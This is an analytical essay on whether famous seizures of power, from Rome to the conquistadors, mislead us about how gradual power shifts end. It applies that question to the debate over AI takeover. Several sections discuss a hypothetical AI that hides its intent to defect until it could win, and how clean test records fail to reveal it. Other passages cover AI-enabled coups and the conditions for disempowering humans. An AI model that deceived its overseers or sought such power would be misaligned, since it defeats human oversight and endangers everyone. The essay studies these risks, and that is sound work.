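# Do famous seizures of power mislead us about how gradual power shifts end?

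## The question and why it matters for AI

Power in a state can shift from one group to another over generations, and these shifts can end in very different ways. In the last century of the Roman Republic, control of the armies gradually passed from the Senate, the council that had long directed Roman policy, to individual generals whose soldiers relied on them for pay and land. In January 49 BC one of these generals, Julius Caesar, led his troops into Italy against the Senate's orders, and the Senate never regained its old control. In Britain, by the usual account, Parliament became more powerful than the Crown over several generations without a comparable seizure of power.

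Whether famous seizures of power are a good guide to how gradual shifts end has some practical importance now, because people are handing a growing share of work and decisions to AI systems, and some arguments about where that leads rely on cases like Rome. The objection to those arguments is that people remember Rome because of how it ended. Shifts that ended quietly are less memorable, so someone who knows only the famous cases will expect every slow decline to end in a sudden seizure of power.

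### Terms, and the ways a shift can end

A *gradual power shift* is a change over years or generations in who actually makes the decisions, while the formal order changes little or late. Romans, for example, went on electing consuls long after the elections stopped deciding who ruled. A *seizure* is a short, deliberate act by which one party takes control that another has not agreed to give up. A *decisive event* is any short episode after which the old holder of power can no longer recover it. A seizure is one kind of decisive event, but a lost war or a state bankruptcy can have the same effect even if nobody planned it.

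A *decisive opportunity* is a moment when an attempt to take control would succeed, whether or not anyone makes it. These moments are hard to find in the historical record because an unused opportunity may leave no trace. Military coups illustrate the difficulty. In the podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups succeed. Soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to make everyone believe that the coup has already won. They capture a radio station and announce a believable victory, which seems confirmed when nobody publicly contradicts it. On this account, a tenth of an army can prevail if the rest never find out how many of their comrades would have resisted. Whether an opportunity existed on a given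 day therefore depends partly on what the officers believed about each other, which can't be learned from troop numbers.

A gradual power shift can end in at least five ways:

- Seizure: the rising party, or sometimes the declining one, takes control in a single act.
- Negotiated transfer: the parties agree on who will hold power and from when, as when a colonial government and an independence movement settle on a date.
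- Absorption with no datable end: the old holder keeps its titles and ceremonies while its decisions come to matter less and less, and no day stands out as the last on which it ruled.
- Reversal: the old holder recovers what it had been losing.
- No ending yet: the shift is still running when someone sits down to count cases.

Some real cases are hard to classify. Davidson contrasts the military coup, which is abrupt and illegal, with the "executive coup", in which an elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law step by step. Venezuela is the main example. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, and by 2020 most observers considered it an authoritarian state, but there is no agreed date on which the old order fell. Under the definitions above, the case counts as absorption because it was not short, although it resembles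 a seizure in that the leader acted deliberately and the opposition never consented. Anyone who counts seizures has to decide whether to include such cases, and the decision will change the total.

### The argument about AI

An agent *defects* when it turns against those it is supposed to serve. An AI system that would defect if it could win has good reason not to try while it would lose, because its developers would notice and retrain it or shut it down. Until its prospects improve, it behaves just as a trustworthy system does, so its developers can learn little from a long record of good conduct about what it will do once defection would succeed.

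A clean test record can be worthless or very informative, depending on how often a system that is only biding its time would slip where someone could see it. Suppose the developers start with a 10% chance that their system is biding its time. If such a system never slips, the chance is still 10% after a thousand clean tests, because both kinds of system would pass them all. If it slips in one test out of a hundred, independently each time, a hundred clean tests lower the chance to about 4%, and five hundred lower it to below 0.1%. Much of the dispute over AI comes from different guesses about this rate.

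Joe Carlsmith (2024) states the worry most clearly in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*. Alignment here means giving AI systems motives that do not lead them to take power. Carlsmith uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean the ability to kill or disempower all humans if one tries, and ties the "first critical try" to the first point, if any, at which AI has that ability. Before that point, people are safe because an attempt would fail, but afterwards their safety depends on the AI not choosing to try. This is a decisive opportunity, as defined above, on a global scale.

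Carlsmith qualifies the idea in ways that matter for any comparison with history. People may not know when the moment arrives. Getting through it safely does not end the risk, since a more powerful system may follow. There may also be no single moment, only a succession of systems, each somewhat more likely than the last to succeed if it tried to take over. And needing to get something right the first time does not make failure likely. Engineers landed people on the moon by first learning what they could in settings where mistakes did less harm, and developers might likewise catch a weaker AI attempting a takeover and learn from it. AI would be different if those safer settings did not resemble the dangerous one.

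Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks that any experiment people are sure to survive must differ from the dangerous situation in exactly that respect. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he compares the problem to judging whether someone can handle a billion dollars by watching how they handle ten dollars. Even someone who has grown no cleverer in between can tell which sum is worth stealing. Yudkowsky accepts that earlier experience can be useful. NASA had learned a good deal from previous space probes when it launched the Mars Observer in 1992, but it still lost contact with the spacecraft three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The question is whether people will have learned enough, and the comparison with space probes cannot settle how much is enough for AI.

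The argument so far covers one AI system at one moment. Carlsmith distinguishes four situations by how many AI agents would have to act and how closely together. Carlsmith doesn't compare them with past regimes, so the last column adds the closest parallels.

| Kind of advantage | What would disempower humans | Carlsmith on the chance of avoiding it | Nearest historical ending |
|---|---|---|---|
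| Unilateral | One AI agent tries, without help from other AIs | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each agent | Seizure by a single general |
| Coordination | Several agents that are able to act together do so | Harder, because people will probably need AIs to guard against other AIs | Seizure by a group of officers |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents grab power within a short period, without any agreement | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them is not enough | A collapse in wartime that several parties exploit |
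| Long-term correlation | Many agents grab power over a long period, without any agreement | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to correct each case | Absorption |

In the short-term kind, a decisive event could come out of a gradual shift without a plot. A war or natural disaster might weaken human institutions enough that many AI systems independently conclude that an attempt to seize power has become worthwhile. Or one system might move first and others join in, expecting to share the gains. This second path resembles Singh's account of coups, in which the visible success of a few changes what everyone else considers prudent.

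### What the sceptics say

Sceptics doubt that a gradual transition among many AI systems will contain a moment of this kind. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares place the central difficulty in "the gap between before and after" an AI becomes able to kill everyone. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Boaz Barak (2025), a computer scientist who works on AI safety, responds that he sees no evidence for such a divide. He argues that capabilities have grown fast but continuously, that different skills pass the human level at different times, and that people with AI tools grow more powerful along with the AIs. If that continues, Barak concludes, "we have more than one chance to get it right."

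Others draw the same inference. Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible*, another review of the book, that continuous progress, even if fairly fast, gives humanity more than one shot. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply, identifies this inference as one of the main points in dispute. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, use Microsoft as an example of power between weakness and dominance, since nobody could easily switch it off but it could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances and not in others, while people watch for problems and correct them.

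A commenter on Barak's essay replies that even if growth is smooth, people still have to apply lessons from failures they can survive to one they cannot. This seems right. A general's army can grow by one legion a year and still, one year, become strong enough to beat the state. But the sceptics' case also rests on what the Senate would notice in the meantime, and Barak's argument on this point is more interesting. For the danger to arrive without warning, generation after generation of AI systems would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds that very unlikely and expects a series of visible, increasingly large failures. In the calculation above, this amounts to assuming that pretenders slip often.

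Another commenter in the same discussion describes how the bet could go wrong. If systems above a certain level of ability can reliably avoid detection, and a takeover becomes feasible only at a much higher level, researchers can study only the pretenders that hide badly and have to hope that what they learn applies to the skilled ones. Nobody knows where either level lies. A slow transition would give researchers more time, but it would not by itself cause a skilled pretender to reveal itself.

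Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They define capability as a system's capacity to solve set tasks and power as its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people allow it to do. They therefore reject the idea of a critical point in AI development after which humans could no longer stay in control. The distinction is also useful for history, since a minister's talent is different from his hold over the treasury. But in a gradual power shift, people hand over the means of control a piece at a time, each for a sensible reason, and the sceptic still needs grounds for thinking that they will stop in time. Narayanan and Kapoor look to business incentives and regulation.

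### Three claims that need different evidence

People who cite Rome in this debate may be claiming that a seizure of power can follow a slow shift, that such seizures are common, or that the shift towards AI will probably end in one.

One sound case is enough to show that something is possible. If Caesar's march did end a long shift of power by force, then slow shifts can end that way, however many others ended peacefully. It doesn't matter here if someone chose the case for its ending, because that is a valid way to show that such endings occur.

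The claim that gradual power shifts commonly end in seizures is about the proportion of all such shifts that ended that way. A list of seizures, however long, cannot show that proportion because it leaves out every shift that ended differently. Testing the claim requires a sample of gradual power shifts chosen without regard to how they ended.

A historical argument that a seizure is likely in the case of AI also needs such a sample, and a reason to think that AI resembles the cases in it. But the claim can have other support. Carlsmith argues from what AI agents could do and what they might want, not from how often past shifts ended in seizures. Evidence that seizures were rare in history would therefore weaken the historical support for the worry without affecting his argument.

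Even if seizures were rare, that would also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a shift that ends without a seizure may still leave the old holder powerless. Venezuela's opposition lost its checks on the president without any single decisive day. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay expects something similar with AI, where growing capability erodes meaningful human control before any AI or group of AIs is in a position to take over. A count that treats every quiet ending as safe would miss such losses.

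The absence of a seizure of power does not show that nobody had the opportunity. Barak doubts that there will be any one decisive day, but accepts that once AI models are deep inside the world's infrastructure, they could do unlimited damage if all of them turned malicious at once. That is a decisive opportunity, though Barak hopes that researchers will be able to measure and monitor the risk by then. Some groups of people may already have such an opportunity. Carlsmith notes that no one person could take over the world alone today, but that some groups might be able to seize power, at least within a single country, if all their members acted together. Carlsmith then asks how much our comfort with this depends on trusting those people's motives, how much it depends on other things, and whether those other things would hold for AI.

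The same question applies to every peaceful ending in the historical record. If the stronger party never had a chance to seize power, its restraint is little evidence of its character, and the arrangements that denied it the chance may be worth copying. If it had a chance and didn't take it, the peace depended on what particular people wanted or feared. Davidson gives the American armed forces as a current example. Their members strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too, so a president attempting a coup could count on little help from them. Replacing the soldiers with machines built to follow the president's orders would remove that obstacle.

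## How choosing cases by their ending distorts the lesson

### Two shares that are easy to confuse

Suppose that history contains 100 gradual shifts of power and 25 seizures, and that 20 of the seizures came at the end of a gradual shift. Then a gradual shift preceded 80% of seizures, but only 20% of gradual shifts ended in a seizure. Someone living through a gradual shift and wondering how it will end needs the 20% figure, but they can't work it out by reading about the 25 seizures alone, because it depends on the total number of gradual shifts.

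The first figure is P(shift | seizure), the chance that a given seizure followed a shift. The second is P(seizure | shift), the chance that a given shift is followed by a seizure. Multiplying the first by the number of seizures and dividing by the number of shifts gives the second. Here, 80% of 25 seizures is 20, and 20 out of 100 shifts is 20%.

A collection of seizures is *selected on the outcome*, which means its cases were chosen because they ended in the way one wants to explain or predict. At best, it can show what share of seizures followed a long decline, which doesn't tell us what share of long declines end in seizure. Even the first share may be misleading if the cases are famous. The fall of an old republic makes a better story than a coup against an obscure government, so famous seizures probably include too many that ended a long decline.

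### How fame changes the count

People who cite history generally use the cases they have heard of, which can select on the outcome without their intending it. Of the 100 gradual shifts in the earlier example, 20 ended in a seizure. If a seizure has a 50% chance of becoming famous and any other ending has a 5% chance, then on average 10 of the 20 seizures and 4 of the 80 other endings will be famous. Someone who knows all 14 famous cases will find that 71% of them ended in a seizure, when the true share is 20%. Checking the facts of each case would not reveal the error, because every case could be real and accurately told.

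The pattern is easier to see in odds, the number of shifts that ended in a seizure divided by the number that did not. The true odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds among the famous cases are 10 to 4, or 2.5. They are ten times higher because a seizure was ten times likelier to become famous. In general:

observed odds = true odds × (chance that a seizure becomes famous ÷ chance that another ending becomes famous)

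The fraction in brackets is the fame ratio. Dividing the observed odds by this ratio gives the true odds. The middle column below shows the share of seizures in a famous list when their true share is 20%. The last column shows their true share when they make up 71% of a famous list.

| Fame ratio | Seizures on the famous list, if the true share is 20% | True share, if the famous list is 71% seizures |
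|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 71% |
| 2 | 33% | 56% |
| 5 | 56% | 33% |
| 10 | 71% | 20% |
| 20 | 83% | 11% |
| 50 | 93% | 5% |

The same list could therefore come from a world in which most gradual shifts end in a seizure or from one in which hardly any do, and the fame ratio can't be worked out from the list itself. A list that contains only seizures, such as those by Caesar and the conquistadors Cortés and Pizarro, is even less useful because it has no other endings to count, and so gives no usable odds to correct. A sceptic who counters the example of Rome with the British Parliament and a few negotiated decolonizations has also picked cases for their endings, and in that collection the ratio is below one.

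Research on revolutions offers some evidence that even specialists spread their attention unevenly. In *The Comparative Method in Practice*, Colin Beck (2017) collected 148 comparative studies of revolution published in English between 1970 and 2009 and recorded the reasons given for choosing cases. Only 65 gave any explicit justification. Of these, 15 appealed to the historical importance of the events, 9 used negative or counterfactual cases, and 3 drew a sample or started from a full population. The share of studies that explained their choice fell from about half in the 1970s to under 40% in the 2000s, although a drop of that size could be due to chance.

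The studies covered 203 events, but twelve of those events made up 39% of all the cases studied. On average, each of the twelve appeared in about 21 studies and each of the rest in about two. A tenfold difference in attention is therefore a plausible assumption, though Beck's figures compare revolutions with one another and not with quiet endings. Importance does not explain the difference well. Nicaragua's revolution of 1979 appears in 39 studies, while Iran's, in the same year and also against a repressive regime with foreign backing, appears in 23. Two of the twelve, El Salvador and Guatemala, were insurgencies that ended in negotiated settlements. Violence may make a case famous even when the attempt to take power fails. A list of famous cases that includes failed attempts will overstate the share of seizures by less.

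### What people record, and what they call a shift

An event can become famous only if someone records it and the record survives. Cirone and Spirling, in *Turning History into Data*, point out that authors choose what to record, governments choose what to publish and elites choose what to preserve, so the surviving data are probably not a random sample. This could favour either seizures or gradual transfers of power. A seizure tends to produce proclamations, trials and memoirs, while a slow transfer of authority over a treasury may leave only account books. But a successful usurper can destroy the evidence that the takeover was a usurpation.

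Historians then choose among the surviving records. In *History, Historiography, and Political Science* (1996), Ian Lustick argued that accounts of the same period differ both in substance and in the background theories used to decide what mattered. Social scientists are likely to be most convinced by accounts that fit their own theories. For example, a researcher looking for slow shifts that ended in a seizure can find histories in which the Roman Senate lost control of the armies over several generations. Other historians describe a republic that still worked tolerably well until a few men misjudged each other in 50 and 49 BC. On that account, Rome had a seizure but perhaps no gradual shift, and it would not count as one of the researcher's cases.

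Even if every case were equally famous, people might call a period a gradual power shift only because it ended in a seizure. In *Reading History Forward*, Jørgen Møller (2020) describes how knowing an outcome shapes which evidence scholars collect, how they define their concepts and which questions they ask. Many social scientists, for example, define medieval parliaments as institutions that constrained rulers, because that is what they later became. According to Møller, who includes his own earlier work in the criticism, popes and kings first summoned these assemblies to exercise power, and nobles, clergy and townspeople only later turned them into a check on that power.

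To explain a seizure of power, historians search the preceding decades for signs of decline, and they usually find some. Fewer people look for such signs when nothing dramatic followed. If Caesar had given up his command in 49 BC, the decades before it might now look like an ordinary run of quarrels among Roman politicians.

Suppose that historians recognise all 20 of the shifts that ended in a seizure but only half of the 80 that ended otherwise. A catalogue of every recognised shift, famous or not, would then contain 20 seizures and 40 other endings, so seizures would make up 33% of it rather than the true 20%. If, as before, half of the seizures and 5% of the other endings are famous, the famous cases would be 10 seizures and 2 other endings, or 83% seizures. In the formula, the labelling adds a factor of 2, giving odds of 0.25 × 2 × 10 = 5, or 5 to 1. Any further filter that keeps seizures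 and other endings at different rates would multiply the odds again, upwards or downwards.

Møller's remedy is to read historians widely before settling on a hypothesis, looking for unexpected developments. This should partly help with the labelling, but historians also know how their stories ended. A stricter researcher would identify each shift from evidence about the years before its ending and apply the same test to periods in which nothing famous happened.

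### Geddes on growth, revolution and inflation

The best-known demonstration of how selecting cases by their outcome can distort serious research is Barbara Geddes's *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). It re-examines several respected arguments in political science with cases or years that the original studies had left out.

Scholars who wanted to know why some developing countries had grown so fast often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers during the years of fastest growth, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. They had not checked whether slow-growing countries repressed labour as well.

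Geddes scored labour repression in developing countries from 1, where unions were free and strikes were legal and fairly common, to 4, where unions were illegal or wholly under government control, strikes never happened, or violence against workers was severe. She then compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, differences in repression were associated with 56% of the variation in growth (an r-squared of .56). Across the wider sample of developing countries, the figure was 7%, with a slight tendency for more repressive countries to grow more slowly. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. Geddes did not rule out an effect, since a test with more variables might still find one.

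The East Asian result shows how researchers can select cases by their outcome without meaning to. Those scholars may have picked their countries by region, but East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year in this period, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region amounted to choosing high growth. A researcher who took gradual power shifts only from countries with a long record of coups would make the same mistake, even without looking at how the individual shifts ended.

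David Collier and James Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, doubt that selection explains the difference between the two samples. Keeping only cases with high outcomes usually makes a real relationship look weaker than it is. In their invented example, the slope falls from .77 to .18. In East Asia, however, the relationship looked stronger. Collier and Mahoney suspect that the difference comes from which countries were chosen and how they were coded. They argue that Chile and Argentina should not count as evidence against the theory, because repression there followed an economic crisis that militant labour movements had helped to cause.

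Their objection is a good one against the East Asian figures. It matters less for the original five countries, where the mistake was different. In the published version of the paper, Geddes distinguishes two errors. Statisticians worry mostly about inferring a relationship from a truncated sample, which tends to hide real effects. Scholars who study a few cases more often assume that a trait shared by all their successes caused the success. Someone who concludes that gradual shifts lead to seizures because every famous seizure followed one makes this second error.

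Geddes next criticised the sociologist Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), which explains the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. In Skocpol's account, foreign military pressure forces a state to attempt reforms. A landed class with its own wealth and some political power resists them, the elite splits, and peasants in self-governing villages take the opportunity to rebel. Skocpol used contrasting cases such as Prussia and Japan to support other parts of this account, but not the claim that foreign pressure starts the process. Geddes found that claim doubtful, since France was arguably the most powerful country in the world in the late eighteenth century and its neighbours had more to fear.

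To test it, she took nine Latin American countries that she judged to have the kind of landed class and villages the theory requires. She counted a country as threatened if it had lost a war and had also either been invaded or lost territory, and then looked for a revolution within the next twenty years.

| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat in the previous 20 years | 1 (Bolivia, defeated in 1935, revolution in 1952) | 7 |
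| No such defeat | 2 (Mexico in 1910, Nicaragua in 1979) | "All others", not counted |

Only Bolivia fitted Skocpol's argument, since seven defeats led to no revolution and two revolutions came without a defeat. Geddes concluded that Skocpol would have reached a different view with a broader range of cases, though she did not consider the test a definitive refutation.

The third error comes from stopping a history too early. The economist Albert Hirschman studied inflation in Chile up to 1961. Prices rose by 33% in both 1958 and 1959, but only by 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961, and Hirschman suggested that groups competing for income would eventually see that the contest was futile. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that they had done so. She thought the policies of one conservative president, who had won with 31% of the vote, better explained the calm years. Collier and Mahoney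 reply that Hirschman was more careful than this suggests, because Geddes's quotation from his conclusion omits a sentence that allows for the opposite reading. They add that stopping too early causes error but not bias, since the mistake can go either way.

That is true of a series of inflation figures, but less so of stories about power. Someone writing in 78 BC could have reported that the general Sulla had marched on Rome, strengthened the Senate and then given up his dictatorship, and classed the shift towards the generals as reversed. Caesar invaded Italy 29 years later, so stopping the story in 78 BC hides a seizure. But storytellers also like to stop at the seizure itself, and then a takeover is recorded as the way the shift ended even if it collapsed after a few years.

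Even a complete list of surviving states may be biased. Geddes imagines that neighbours conquered and absorbed every sixteenth-century state that failed to adopt some military innovation. Every state left in the eighteenth century would then have the innovation, so a random sample of them could not show whether it had mattered. For power shifts, this kind of loss could weaken the sceptics' case. If some states disappeared because an ally or a mercenary army took them over, a list of surviving states would contain too few seizures.

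### What Geddes's table shows about risk

Jasjeet Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, accepts Geddes's criticism of how Skocpol chose her cases but argues that Geddes misread her own table. Seven defeats without a revolution show that defeat doesn't always bring revolution, and the revolutions in Mexico and Nicaragua show that revolution doesn't require defeat, but defeat could still make revolution more likely. Testing that requires comparing the chance of revolution after a defeat with the chance when there was no defeat.

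One of the eight defeats in the table was followed by a revolution, or 12.5%. The chance of revolution without a defeat depends on the cell that Geddes left uncounted. Sekhon fills it by counting twenty-year blocks, to match Geddes's time limit. A cautious version uses only the four countries that appear nowhere else in the table, which together had 684 years without a defeat or a revolution, or about 34 blocks. Adding the two revolutions that came without a defeat gives 2 in 36, or 1 in 18. Counting such years from all nine countries gives about 67 blocks and lowers the chance to about 1 in 34. On these figures, revolution was roughly two to four times as likely after a defeat.

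If the observations are independent, Sekhon calculates, there is about a 94% probability that revolution really was more likely after a defeat. They are probably not independent, because Peru and Bolivia lost the same wars in 1839 and 1883. The result also depends on Bolivia, whose revolution came 17 years after its defeat. If the limit were fifteen years instead of twenty, none of the eight defeats would count as being followed by a revolution. Sekhon also notes that a weak state may be more likely both to be attacked and to have a revolution, in which case defeat and revolution would tend to occur together even if one didn't cause the other. His reanalysis is a reason to reconsider Skocpol's claim, but it includes far too few cases to confirm it.

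Most arguments about gradual power shifts, on both sides, lack the comparison he asks for. Suppose a fair count found that 20% of gradual shifts ended in a seizure. If only 2% of comparable states with no such shift suffered a seizure over the same length of time, a gradual shift would go along with ten times the usual risk, even though most shifts would end some other way. If the figure for the other states were also 20%, a gradual shift would go along with no extra risk. We cannot distinguish these two situations by counting gradual shifts alone.

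Collier and Mahoney raise a different objection to the Latin American test. Skocpol had limited her theory to wealthy, politically ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, and had explicitly set aside Mexico in 1910 and Bolivia in 1952. If revolutions have other causes in former colonies, the new cases do not test her claim. Sekhon, like Geddes, sees no clear reason for this restriction. The table cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about which cases are comparable.

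### What cases chosen by their ending are good for

The dispute has become less active since the 1990s. Jason Seawright writes in *Beyond Mill* that other scholars contested the early criticisms about selection bias, and that writers on qualitative methods no longer give those criticisms sustained attention. A more recent criticism is that comparing a few cases to find causes requires implausible assumptions. But scholars who defended choosing cases by outcome defended it for particular uses, which did not include estimating how often something happens.

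One of these uses is discovery. Collier and Mahoney argue that when little is known about an outcome, a researcher may learn more from studying one or two instances closely than from a broad comparison made without enough knowledge to define or measure anything well. Geddes agrees that such cases are ideal for learning in detail how an outcome comes about. To learn how a general turns a legal command into personal rule, for example, a researcher has to study generals who did it.

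Studying a case closely does not remove the selection bias, however. Extreme outcomes tend to have unusual causes, and a researcher who finds those causes may then expect them everywhere. Collier and Mahoney call this "complexification based on extreme cases". They suspect Michael Porter did this when he studied ten successful trading nations and concluded that each faced unique problems. Likewise, Caesar's quarrel with his political enemies may explain a good deal about January 49 BC but very little about how power shifts usually end.

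In *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study*, Douglas Dion (1998) defends choosing cases by their outcome as the right way to test whether one thing is *necessary* for another. For example, a single social revolution without a state crisis would refute the claim that such revolutions happen only when the state is in crisis, so the researcher should collect revolutions and check each one for a crisis. Crises that led to no revolution are irrelevant, because the claim is not that a crisis is enough to cause one.

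Dion also shows that such a test may need very few cases. Suppose a researcher gives even odds that crises are necessary for revolutions, and assumes that if they are not, half of all revolutions would still follow a crisis. Finding one revolution that followed a crisis raises the probability that crises are necessary from 50% to 67%. Four in a row raise it to 94%, and a fifth raises it past 95%.

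The same reasoning applies to seizures of power. If a seizure required a gradual shift, people could prevent it by stopping the shift, even if shifts rarely end that way. A list of famous seizures could support the claim that a gradual shift is necessary, and that claim may be more useful in practice than knowing how often shifts end in seizures. A single seizure with no gradual shift before it would refute the strict form of the claim.

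But the small numbers are enough only if the supposed condition would otherwise be present half the time. If it would be present before 90% of revolutions anyway, the researcher needs nearly thirty cases in a row with the condition to reach the same confidence. Dion considers this the hardest objection to Skocpol, since a critic may reply that a brief look at any country will reveal a state in crisis. Gradual power shifts are at least as easy to find. In almost any government, over almost any fifty years, somebody is gaining influence at somebody else's expense, so five seizures that each followed a gradual shift would be weak evidence that the shift was necessary. Dion also concedes that cases chosen by their ending cannot show how often that ending occurs.

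## Lists of famous takeovers and what they can prove

People who bring history into the debate about AI usually cite a short list of striking cases. What such a list can prove depends on how its compiler found the cases and on whether anyone knows in how many situations the same thing could have happened.

### Three conquerors

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, written for the research project AI Impacts, offered three cases from the early sixteenth century as evidence that an AI could take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined. Some writers on AI have assumed otherwise. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he and his local allies took the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured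 the emperor in an ambush and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

Kokotajlo concludes that it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer large parts of the world quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, little knowledge of the place, quarrelling leaders, and technology and cunning only somewhat better than the defenders'. He thinks this makes a takeover by a small AI less implausible than people sometimes think, although he adds that the cases prove nothing about AI. In later comments he made the stronger claim that a tiny group without a god-like advantage could have a good shot at taking over a large region. Successes alone can support "occasionally possible", but "a good shot" is a claim about frequency, so supporting it requires counting the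 failures too.

Kokotajlo anticipates the charge of cherry-picking by pointing out that the three men came from the same small region within a few decades, and that dozens of lesser conquerors followed them. Luck or rare genius would explain such a cluster poorly, so something about Spain and Portugal at that time probably helped. But the same closeness makes the cases less useful as evidence about small forces in general. They are closer to one case than to three, because the men had similar ships, weapons and experience, and Pizarro probably learned from Cortés.

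Kokotajlo also maintains that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success, on the grounds that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas and that there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. This argument counts targets rather than attempts, and he lists no failed expeditions, though some are well known. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men, and only four of those who marched inland reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men and died three years later without having conquered anything. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513.

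Both attacks on the great American empires succeeded. The success rate is lower if we count every small expedition that set out to conquer territory, but nobody can tell how much lower without a full list. One reason to count only the attacks on empires is that the Spaniards' best method was to take the emperor hostage, and Florida had no emperor. But then the lesson applies only to small forces that attack centralised states.

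His most persuasive answer is that he predicted the third case. On the morning he began writing, he had never heard of Afonso. The first two cases led him to expect similar events elsewhere at about that time, so he looked for a third example and found one. This is better evidence than a case picked because it fits, since the search could have failed, but how much better depends on how likely it was to fail. Suppose that such a search finds a third conqueror 95% of the time if the pattern is real, and 70% of the time if the first two were flukes, because history is full of conquerors. Finding one then raises the probability of a real pattern from 50% to only 58%. He was also looking for another success. A search for all small expeditions of the period, including those that failed, would have been a harder test.

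### The argument about disease

Several readers objected that disease, more than cunning or technology, explained the American conquests. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases wrecked both empires because their people had no immunity. An epidemic killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived and set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Africa, where people had immunity, Europeans could not conquer much territory until the late nineteenth century.

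Kokotajlo noted that plague played no part in Afonso's success. He also thought disease could not make up for the difference in numbers. If an epidemic cut an empire's strength by 90%, an attacker outnumbered 10,000 to one would still be outnumbered 1,000 to one. Barnett rejected this arithmetic, arguing that a society that loses most of its people and its chain of command loses far more than 90% of its ability to fight.

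At first Kokotajlo conceded that his claims applied only to "times of chaos & disruption". After reading three history books, he wrote that his original claims had been correct after all. He may be right about how Cortés won. By his reading, smallpox reached the Aztecs only after their emperor was dead and Cortés had found his most important allies. But books about successful conquests are a poor guide to how often such attempts succeed.

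He had suggested a better test during the exchange, which was to check whether small bands of outsiders took over parts of Europe after the Black Death. He expected that they mostly had not, and agreed that many such takeovers would be good evidence for the importance of disease. If he is right, disease alone is not enough, and fourteenth-century Europe provides many examples of weakened states that no small force conquered. Researchers would still need to find out whether any small force with comparable advantages had tried.

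Another participant quoted a military historian who disputes that the Spaniards' technological advantage was modest. The historian argues that horses, steel, ocean-going ships and disciplined formations would each probably have given an Old World army an overwhelming advantage, and that a Roman legion would have had much the same advantages if it could have crossed the Atlantic. If so, Cortés and Pizarro show that a small force can win when its advantage is large, which few people doubted. Afonso's enemies on land had cannons too, but the same historian considers Portuguese warships unbeatable in the Indian Ocean.

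None of the three conquests was a gradual power shift. Spaniards arrived and overpowered the Aztec and Inca rulers within a few years, without those rulers having left more and more decisions to them over generations. The conquests therefore don't count as evidence for either side about how gradual shifts end. They do suggest that a party with very few resources can sometimes have a decisive opportunity.

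### A catalogue of precedents

A recent essay on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, contains a much longer list. Its author describes thirteen ways such a system could go wrong and gives historical or biological precedents for each, including the Norman conquest of England, Soviet quotas for nails, milk adulterated with melamine, and cancer. The author aims to answer people who dismiss these worries as fantasy by showing that similar things have already caused serious harm.

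The cases of hired soldiers who turned on their employers are closer to gradual power shifts than the conquistadors' conquests are. The sultans of Egypt bought and trained slave soldiers, the Mamluks, who came to control the army, the forts and the treasury and then overthrew the dynasty. The Janissaries, an elite infantry of the Ottoman Empire, also began as the ruler's slaves. Over generations they gained wealth and political influence, killed reforming sultans and blocked changes to the army, until Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826. The author separately describes the British East India Company, a trading firm that acquired an army and the right to collect taxes and ended up governing much of India.

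Even a list of disasters contains several kinds of ending. The Mamluk case is a seizure, the Janissary case is a reversal, and much of the East India Company's rise was closer to absorption, though it also involved battles. Someone who remembered only that all three were listed as dangers would miss these differences.

The catalogue leaves out employers whose soldiers stayed loyal. Popes have employed Swiss guards since 1506, and most of the guard died defending Clement VII when imperial troops sacked Rome in 1527. An author collecting betrayals has no reason to mention such cases, but they are needed to estimate how often hired soldiers betray their employers.

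The author sometimes claims more than the cases can support, for instance that revolutionary movements "almost always" discover that their most urgent task is to grab power. The examples are the Bolsheviks, the Jacobins, the Chinese Communists and the movements that won in Cuba and Iran, all of which took control of a state. A movement that never tried to do so would be much less likely to come to mind. The catalogue does support the weaker claim that the dangers it describes have some precedent, though some precedents are closer than others. A tumour that diverts the body's blood supply is a looser parallel to a political takeover than an army that removes its sultan.

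### Sixteen rivalries, twelve wars

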